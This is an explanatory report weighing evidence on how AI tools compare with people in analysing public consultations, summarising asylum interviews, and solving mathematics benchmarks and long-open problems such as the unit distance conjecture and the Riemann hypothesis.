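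The Incubator for AI, the government unit that built Consult, evaluated the tool on that other consultation, on disability benefits. For its *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses. The unit measured agreement with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of Consult's themes that a reviewer accepts and the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult finds. If a reviewer chooses themes A and C and Consult chooses only A, the shares are 1 and 1/2, and F1 is 2/3. Consult's average score against a reviewer was 0.816, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The unit concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

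Consult's agreement scores don't show how it compares with people, because the reviewers all started from its labels and changed only what they thought was wrong. Suppose Consult assigns theme A, one reviewer adds B and another adds C. Consult scores 0.67 against each reviewer, but the reviewers score only 0.50 against each other, even though both think Consult missed something. In practice, the reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed only 6,498. Comparing Consult with people would have required some reviewers to label the responses without seeing its labels.

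The evaluation also found that the reviewers' changes moved themes by an average of only half a place in the ranking of the most common themes. But this check excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses, which would include any argument made only by a small minority. Consult did perform about equally well on responses from people with and without a disability (0.819 and 0.815).

The Department for Transport ran a fairer test of its own tool, which uses Google's Gemini models. For its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), people analysed the answers to 11 questions without seeing the tool's output. The tool found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75%, but half of the themes it produced matched none of theirs. Some of these may be real themes that the people missed or thought unimportant, and the tool may have invented others. No second team analysed the same answers,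 so we can't tell whether other people would have found more of the 165 themes than the tool did.

The department did compare the tool with human analysts on the next step, assigning themes to responses. On the questions where this was possible, the tool generally agreed with the analysts at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that it matches people at this one part of the work.

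In ordinary use, officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list of themes. This check should catch common themes but can easily miss rare ones. If 1% of responses contain a theme, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing it. The traditional method has the same weakness, because the department's guidance recommends building the list from 100 to 200 responses. The tool reads every response and has a separate step for rare themes, so it could be fairer to minority views than the method it replaces. The blind test covered only main themes, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

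The Department for Transport found no evidence that its AI tool was less accurate for some demographic groups, although Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* states that it was. The few significant differences by ethnicity were under three percentage points and favoured minority groups. But the test was limited to three questions and to assigning themes. The department recruited participants online, and they included just seven people without formal qualifications and eleven aged 70 or over.

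The Department for Transport estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, assuming people would otherwise analyse every response thoroughly. For very large consultations, officials sometimes read only a sample. The saving would then be smaller, but the tool would analyse more responses than the officials did.

Canada's government has published less about its methods. It used several language models to sort more than 11,000 submissions on its AI strategy, and says they put at least 90% of responses in the right category. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that the government did not explain how it defined success, and mentions no comparison with human analysts. In the published summary, the government says that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent but not how many did so, so readers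 can't tell whether most respondents held this view or only a vocal minority.

Even a perfect summary represents only the people who responded. More than a third of the Canadian respondents who named their industry worked in technology. AI may worsen this problem by making it easy to submit many plausible responses. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that a tool for objecting to British planning applications already exists. Faster sorting helps officials cope with the volume, but the number of objections is a poor measure of public opinion if one person can submit a hundred.

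### Summarising asylum interviews

An asylum interview is one person's account, so leaving out a point can't be justified by saying that few people made it. Britain's Home Office uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. In its 2024 pilot, caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than a comparison group, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The caseworkers logged their own times, and the two groups handled different cases (334 with summaries and 95 without).

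Technical specialists checked every summary first and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers later found decisions of similar quality in both groups, but this finding covers only cases whose summaries had passed the check. The pilot therefore can't show what happens when a caseworker relies on one of the faulty summaries. No one measured how often a person summarising the same transcripts would make a serious mistake, either.

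The Home Office also reports that 23% of the 26 users surveyed (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries, and that only 42% (about eleven) thought they contained the right amount of information. Some users complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, which makes them slower to check.

The Home Office fully introduced the tool in April 2026. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from the campaign organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, reports that caseworkers have no duty to check a summary against the transcript. Applicants don't learn that the Home Office has used AI in their case, and can't see or correct the summary. When a member of parliament asked about error rates in April, the minister responsible pointed to the 2024 pilots (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

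A 9% failure rate would be more worrying if the failures were concentrated among certain applicants, such as those who spoke through an interpreter. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) raises the question of whether failures vary by nationality and language. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that its pilot was too small to test every group.

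## How do AI systems compare with people on mathematics problems already solved?

Solved mathematics problems allow a cleaner comparison than summaries of debates, because experts can usually agree on whether an answer is right. The best AI systems perform at gold-medal level in the leading school competition and can prove most of the short research results that specialists set them. But few tests have given people and AI systems the same problems under the same conditions. In First Proof, the most careful test of research mathematics so far, people scored ten out of ten because the organisers used only problems that people had already solved.

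### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Olympiad contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. However, they took up to three days on some problems, and people first translated the problems into a formal language for them. Two mathematicians with Olympiad experience, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions at the company's request.

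Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points in 2025 without extra time or translated problems. The Olympiad's markers graded its work, and the organisers confirmed the score. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that an OpenAI model also scored 35. It kept to the same time limit, but three former medallists graded it for OpenAI, and the organisers did not confirm the result. Both models solved the first five problems but failed the sixth. Five of the 630 human contestants scored 42.

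AI developers claimed perfect scores of 42 for the 2026 Olympiad, a score that 7 of the 666 human contestants achieved. Such a claim deserves as much weight as Google's 2025 result only if the Olympiad's own markers graded the work and the model kept to the time limit. Even an official 42 would only put a model level with those seven contestants, because 42 is the maximum.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a harder benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours to days. Expert mathematicians wrote and peer-reviewed them, according to *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026). The problems range from advanced undergraduate level in Tier 1 to research level in Tier 4. Each answer is an integer or a symbolic expression, so a program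 can mark it.

Marking only the final answer doesn't test whether a model can prove it. Suppose a problem asks how many arrangements of 50 objects meet some condition. A model that works out the first few cases, spots a pattern and extends it to 50 gets full marks if the pattern holds, even though it has proved nothing. Problem writers can choose answers that are hard to guess, but a high score is still better evidence that a model can find right answers than that it can prove them.

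Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Epoch released the corrected set in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Earlier scores were too low if models had given correct answers to problems whose official answers were wrong. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a model that could solve 60% of the problems would have scored about 35% (0.6 × 0.58). The real effect was probably smaller, because a mistake in a problem's wording doesn't always change its answer.

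The errors can't explain the rise on Tier 4. Even if 42% of its original problems were faulty and the best model of July 2025 had answered all of those correctly, the model's true score would have been only about 47%. But scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable unless someone reruns the older models.

OpenAI also has a conflict of interest. It funded FrontierMath, and Abouzaid and colleagues report that the company has access to some of the problems and their solutions. Epoch holds the full set, so it can check whether an OpenAI model does better on the problems the company has seen. A large gap would suggest that the model's overall score is inflated.

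Epoch also tested people, in a competition in spring 2025. About 40 strong students and subject specialists worked in eight teams on 23 problems, with internet access and four and a half hours. The average team solved about 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%. Counting every problem that at least one team solved raises the human score to about 35%, but that allows people eight attempts and the model one. The teams also had less than 12 minutes per problem, though members could divide the work. The result is a fair baseline for people working quickly but a poor guide to what specialists could do in a week, and o4-mini is long out of date.

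### Unpublished problems and expert referees

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tries to avoid these weaknesses. Abouzaid and colleagues objected that most mathematics benchmarks use contest questions, which don't resemble research. Models had also become so good at searching the literature that it was hard to tell whether one had solved a problem or found the solution. They therefore chose questions from their own research that they had solved but never posted online or presented in a talk. Most were lemmas, intermediate results needed for a larger proof. The systems had to write proofs, which only experts could grade.

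In February 2026 the organisers published ten such questions with encrypted answers, which they unlocked about a week later. Anyone could try any AI system on them. The organisers did not grade the attempts or check whether people had helped, so this round produced claims of success but no scores. The Sociable reports that publicly available models confidently offered proofs of all ten, but that only two were correct.

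OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of the solutions were probably correct, although the company also gave the number as five. The Sociable reports that mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of the six, and that Pachocki admitted the week-long effort's methodology was weak.

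In the June round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of four AI systems on ten new problems with proofs of up to eight pages. They ran every system themselves, allowing 24 hours for the whole set and no human help. They accepted only systems built on publicly available models, which excluded the companies' strongest internal models. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. The other three were academic harnesses that call such models repeatedly.

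Thirty specialists graded the solutions, with two or three assigned to each, and did not know which system had written which. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected, and the first two ratings counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone checking the correction. A correct proof could not fail only for poor writing or missing citations. The organisers then settled on one verdict for each solution.

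### What the systems solved in June

ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, received passing verdicts on six of the ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) received five each, and Princeton's harness, which suffered technical faults, received one. Together, the four systems solved seven problems. Some verdicts were close, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil "six or seven" and ChatGPT four to five.

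Ten problems are also too few to rank systems with similar scores. If they were a random sample of such problems, a score of six would be compatible with a true success rate between about 31% and 83%.

ProofCouncil passed one problem without reproducing the human answer. In this problem, a total weight of 1 is split among several items, and each item is kept independently with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which the chance of keeping a total weight of at least p is at least p, however the weight is split. This condition fails at p = 0.4. With three equal weights, at least two items must be kept to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

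The contributors had proved the inequality for every p up to 10^−46 by connecting it to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil did not make this connection. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also showed that the inequality fails everywhere between 1/3 and 1 except at 1/2. The referees thought the 2/k result was new. Neither answer settles most values of p below 1/3.

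ProofCouncil also solved a problem about a random equation. Its method differed from the contributors' and gave a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

The failures were often hard to spot. On a problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result in a few steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. More generally, the referees found that the systems worked through routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, so a reader who checks only the easy parts of such a proof will overrate it.

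Richard Schwartz contributed a geometry problem that three systems solved by adapting his published proof of a similar result. In places they copied his terminology and even his labels, and none properly credited him. Solving an unpublished problem therefore does not always require a new idea. The copying doesn't make the solutions wrong, and recognising that an old proof can be adapted is a useful skill.

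The contributors also estimated how hard their problems were for people. The table lists the six problems for which they gave a length of time. ProofCouncil produced nothing on the lattice problem because of server errors, so only three systems attempted it.

| Problem | Human time, as the contributors estimated it | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
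| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | 2 to 3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| Random equation | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

Except on the easiest problems, the time people took to solve a problem did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested that the problems the systems failed to solve were further from anything in the literature. That fits the geometry problem but not the lattice problem, whose contributors knew of little related work and thought their argument was novel. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro still found a proof with the same general strategy, at a cost of $11.

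### Did people outperform AI?

*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported the June results in *Nature*. The best AI system solved six of the ten problems, and mathematicians had solved all ten. The headline is true in that sense, but the test included only problems that somebody had already solved, so people could not have scored less than ten.

That score also combines the work of 17 named contributors, who each worked on one problem in their own field. ProofCouncil attempted all ten problems, each in a different field, within a day. No mathematician attempted the whole set under those conditions, and one who did would probably solve far fewer than six. The June result therefore shows that the best system did worse than a group of specialists with time to choose and pursue their own problems, but not that a typical research mathematician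 would have beaten it.

Some features of the test favoured people. Before choosing the problems, the organisers tried candidate problems on several strong AI models for up to 30 minutes each, and those models solved none of the final ten. They dropped two other candidates because an AI system had found that the answer followed quickly from published work.

Other features favoured the AI systems. Several problems specified exactly what to prove, whereas a researcher often spends much of the time working out which statement is true. The months spent on the lattice problem included finding the result as well as proving it. It was also clear that a short proof existed, if only because someone had set the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues consider asking good questions and inventing useful definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they had no proposal for testing either skill.

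### The October round

The gap had narrowed by the October round, in which ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven without an academic harness, according to First Proof (2026). The systems collectively solved all ten, matching the specialists' combined result on correctness.

Part of the rise came from newer models. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among the models inside ProofCouncil, which had relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. But the rounds are not strictly comparable. The October problems had proofs of up to 12 pages, and referees scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. The organisers also introduced negative marks, so that a wrong answer would score worse than no answer. They describe ProofCouncil's gain as two problems, although the verdicts published in June imply three. They may be counting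 the lattice problem as solved in June, because they thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it without the server errors.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report an even higher score on the June problems. Their new harness, built mostly at UCLA, passed on all ten, though one pass was for a partial result. The October scores are much better evidence, because a language model, not expert referees, accepted these proofs, and the human solutions had been public since June.

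ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, but it cost $1,888 for all ten problems, compared with $36 for Astra. Each additional solution therefore cost about $926. Costs had fallen since June, when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 and ProofCouncil about $3,200, but the organisers worry that mathematicians without large budgets could lose access to the best tools. A harness built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run, still cost about $2,000 and made major errors on every problem.

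The systems also still had difficulty writing mathematics well. The referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct. Experts have to spend time checking a proof that is hard to follow, even if it is correct.

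## Can AI systems solve mathematics problems that people could not?

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Human involvement ranged from typing a short prompt to steering a model for weeks. Success is still uncommon in studies that count failures. In a systematic test on 68 open problems, the best model solved two on a fixed budget.

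### The results from May to November

On 20 May, OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about points in a plane.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the company's top model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point in a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A counterexample has a constant nonzero determinant but sends two different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Anyone with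 algebra software can check a proposed counterexample by multiplying out the formulas.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed around the start of August. One of the ten was the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is an algebraic description of symmetries, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it. Another advance concerned how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour when a line in one of k colours joins every two points. With two colours the answer is six, and OpenAI's model proved that the number grows faster than exponentially as k increases. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had worked on this problem, wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

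On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid such as water can break down. In a breakdown, or singularity, a smooth flow would reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, that a singularity can arise even when no external force pushes the fluid.

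OpenAI released hundreds of results at once on 6 October, and three more on 26 October, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes:

- The Kakeya conjecture concerns shapes that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such a shape can have zero volume, but the conjecture claims that it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof for any number.
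- The Exponential Time Hypothesis claims that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they get bigger, whatever the method. OpenAI claims a disproof. If it is right, faster methods exist, though they may not be practical.
- The Yang–Mills problem asks whether a theory that physicists use to describe forces between particles makes sense as mathematics. OpenAI claims to have proved that the theory exists in this sense.

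Reports differ on the size of the release of 6 October because they count different things. OpenAI counted 722 manuscripts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives 706 results, which looks like a count of papers, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 results. Several manuscripts can deal with the same problem. For example, two of them give different proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* describes the release as over 700 papers with solutions or progress on 372 families of problems. Because "progress" can fall short of a solution, even the lower counts probably overstate how many problems OpenAI's model solved.

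The table shows the standing of each result in early December 2026, or at the latest date for which there is a report.

| Date | Problem | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture (false) | Accepted |
| July | Jacobian conjecture (false) | Accepted; Gowers lists it as solved |
| August | Non-sofic group, colour puzzle and eight others | Gowers treats them as solved |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | Formally checked, but the Lean code and the paper do not match |
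| 6 October | 377 results | Mixed: some formally checked, others under review |
| 26 October | Kakeya conjecture (true) | Under review in late October |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis (false) | Under review in late October |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills existence | Withheld, so outsiders cannot check it |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes without external force | Claimed |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (true) | Formally checked; no readable account yet |

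### The unit distance conjecture

The number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane depends on how the points are arranged. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2n. Erdős found that a finer grid gives more. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are one unit apart when they are five spaces apart along a row or column, or three spaces apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 points one unit away, which gives about 6n pairs.

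Spacings with more of these coincidences give still more pairs. The best grids have about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, so the exponent falls very slowly towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 however the points are arranged. He could prove only a much weaker limit, that the number of pairs stays below a constant times n^(3/2). This follows because two circles of radius one cross at most twice, so two points can't share three neighbours at distance one.

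OpenAI's counterexample has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked the argument and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

The construction treats each point as a complex number, a + bi. Erdős's steps are then numbers such as (3 + 4i)/5, which have length one and a limited denominator. To find more such numbers, the construction uses number fields, which are larger number systems that include the solutions of chosen equations. A larger field can supply many more steps, but it usually also has a larger root discriminant, roughly a measure of how thinly the field's whole numbers are spread. As the root discriminant rises, the number of unit distances falls. The construction avoids this loss with an infinite tower of fields, each containing the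 one before, in which the root discriminant stays bounded. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to build such towers.

The main tool was therefore over 60 years old, and the new step was to apply it to a question about distances between points. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) soon gave a specific value for δ, where the original proof had shown only that some δ exists. Within a week, other researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

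Another AI system later arrived at a similar approach. For *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access, in a harness that passed partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds, it produced a 22-page draft built on the same kind of tower. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, so this is weaker evidence than the original discovery, but it suggests that more than one company's models could find the idea.

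### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to almost all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at the negative even integers. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The hypothesis matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from the standard estimate. There are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is wrong by less than one part in 100 million.

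Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic had already asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis in the summer. Claude did not prove it, but raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

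Alpöge's successful attempt took about six weeks, and he described it in a four-page note on 20 November. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the dates from the note. Serious work began on 6 October, at first with existing methods. By 20 October Alpöge and Claude were trying various approaches, including one based on the distribution of primes. They made the main breakthrough on 15 November by combining several techniques, and a day later they had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

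Alpöge says he chose the direction of the research and steered Claude towards a promising approach. He was unusually well prepared to do this because he is a number theorist who had wanted to solve the problem since childhood. Quanta Magazine reports that his expertise played a major part in repeated attempts with Claude to get closer to the result.

Claude supplied important ideas as well as calculations. For example, the argument uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of a quantity X, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also acknowledged that he had not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetric functions, so he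 can't have guided Claude closely through those parts.

This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude and announced the result the day after the company's stock market debut. He hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing power he used, so nobody else can work out exactly who did what. The proof doesn't depend on his word, though. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the day after he released it as 17 million lines of Lean code.

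By December, nobody had published a complete version of the proof that people could read. Several reports repeat a joke that Claude's written version ran to 250,000 pages, for which Alpöge has apologised, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

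People may also have been closer to a proof than the result suggests. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Several people then used AI to find possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*. If Masullo can fix them, his proof will show that people could solve the Riemann hypothesis without AI, even if AI helped to solve it first.

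### How much did people help?

Quanta Magazine reports that almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt to a model. People still chose the problems and decided what to publish. In August, they also prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But nobody needed to know how to solve a problem before asking the model to try, so the model had a high degree of autonomy.

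Even when a prompt is simple, the reported result may reflect a great deal of selection. OpenAI's unreleased model found the unit distance counterexample while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, and the company then announced the success. On 1 September, after rumours that Anthropic was close to solving a Millennium problem, OpenAI put a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing to work on a group of problems. It announced its Navier–Stokes solution a week later. The rumours may have helped, since a problem that someone else has apparently solved is more likely to be within reach.

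The Riemann proof needed far more human guidance than most of the October results. Claude found only a related result when simply asked to try in the summer, but later found a full proof when Alpöge steered it. It is unclear how much of the difference came from his guidance, because Anthropic may have improved the model between the two attempts, and Alpöge's may have used much more computing. A fair test would give the same model the same amount of computing with and without his guidance.

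When nobody steers the model, a company can also automate much of the selection. It can run the model on thousands of problems, use Lean to reject false proofs and ask mathematicians to look only at the proofs that pass.

### How often do the systems fail?

Models with very different abilities could solve the same number of open problems if they tried different numbers of them. To produce 377 results, a model that solves 30% of the problems it tries would need to try about 1,260, while one that solves 3% would need to try about 12,600. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out that the most impressive results have come from AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

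*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested several models on the same 68 open problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them for their mathematical interest and difficulty from the 652 unsolved problems on a website that catalogues Erdős's questions. All were open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean without human help.

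GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Across all their attempts, including those outside the fixed budget, the researchers spent more than $220,000 on computing and solved five problems, which is over $44,000 per solved problem. OpenAI put the cost of finding its ten August results at about $2,000, or $200 each. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the problems were different. OpenAI's figure also covers the computing needed to find the solutions it published, and probably leaves out attempts on problems that its model failed to solve. Including those could raise the cost per solution many times over.

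The 3% figure may also understate what the models can do. Bloom chose hard problems, and a model would get no credit for a correct argument that it failed to translate into Lean. More money and human guidance can also improve results. By late October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, with or without AI (Epoch AI, 2026). Erdős died in 1996, so his problems had been open for at least 30 years, and solving a quarter of them within about three months would have been extraordinary before 2026.

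The test also guards against mistaking an old solution for a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions already in the literature, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Epoch AI reports that the training data of every model it tested ended before any of the 17 problems had a known solution.

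### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

People regained the lead this autumn in a contest involving elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rational points are the solutions in which x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. On y² = x³ − 2, one such point is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at another rational point, (129/100, 383/1000). Repeating steps like this produces infinitely many rational points from the first one.

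The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all its rational points, apart from a finite number. This curve has rank 1, and most others have rank 0 or 1. Mathematicians don't know whether there is a limit to how large the rank can be, so they compete to find curves with high ranks. To prove that a curve's rank is at least 30, someone has to find 30 independent points on it, which is hard to do but easy to check.

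In 2006 the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, and 18 years later he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. In September 2026 Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31, as Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports. Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that the search took days. People were also involved, and the record list *Rank ≥ 31* (2026) credits the curve of rank at least 31 to Alpöge and Howell.

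A month later, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li reached 32. theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on 17 October that the record had returned to its former holders, and *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the 32 points. On 19 November Quanta Magazine described the race as evidence of AI's current limits. This seems right for this kind of search, where specialists know which families of curves are worth exploring. But a lead of one, regained within weeks, shows only that the best people are still competitive. The evidence for a human advantage would be stronger if AI systems kept trying and failed to catch up.

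### Gowers on what the models are good at

In early August, a few days after OpenAI's ten results, Gowers said he found them extraordinarily impressive but doubted that models were better than all people at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, they would be producing a very large number of results, because they work so fast.

He noticed that the most famous successes were mostly examples or counterexamples, such as a surprising arrangement of points, rather than proofs that something is always true. He did not think that models have a special talent for counterexamples, partly because almost any proof involves finding something, such as a useful intermediate statement. He thought models found these examples because they know a great deal of mathematics and can try many approaches that a person would consider unpromising. Some kinds of example are easy to find this way,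 by testing standard objects one after another, combining them by standard methods, or picking an object at random and showing that it probably works.

Gowers thought that people might still be better at judging which approaches are promising. If a proof takes 12 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^12 possible lines of argument, too many to try. A mathematician who can rule out eight of the ten choices at each step has only 2^12, or 4,096, left. Gowers's own experience suggested that models lacked this judgement. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often claimed one reduction to a narrower problem after another without making any obvious progress. He also reported that experts who were amazed by an AI solution often decided later that the approach was not very novel, and that a suitable person could have found it with a small hint.

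The evidence against models was mixed even then. The Decoder reports that the same model had twice solved a problem at the first attempt after Gowers had spent considerable time on it. The autumn's results also weaken parts of his argument. He had noted that there was no flood, and OpenAI's October release looks very much like one. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function's zeros keep at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. It is a general statement, as are the Riemann hypothesis and the Kakeya conjecture. Gowers had expected rapid change and wrote that his post might soon be interesting mainly as a record of early August.

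His explanation could still be correct. He proposed that a clear sign of broader ability would be a proof whose method is new and surprising but seems natural in hindsight. His example was the 2016 solution of the cap set problem, which asks how many points can be chosen from a certain kind of finite grid with no three in a line. The solution used a method unlike anything he had considered, and it quickly led to much further work.

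It is too early to tell whether the Riemann proof meets this standard. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told colleagues that the proof contains basically all the number theory of the past 50 years, according to Quanta Magazine. That fits Gowers's picture of a system that combines known tools using very broad knowledge. But early reviewers also describe a core idea, which is to apply methods from the Weil conjectures (a group of theorems about equations over finite number systems) to the ordinary integers. Many number theorists had hoped for such a connection. If Claude, rather than Alpöge, found how to make it, the proof would be much better evidence of the judgement that Gowers thought models lacked.

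### Choosing questions and inventing concepts

People posed all the famous problems in this sequence. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 and Erdős posed his conjecture in 1946, and later mathematicians decided these questions mattered. A model asked to prove a known conjecture benefits from that work.

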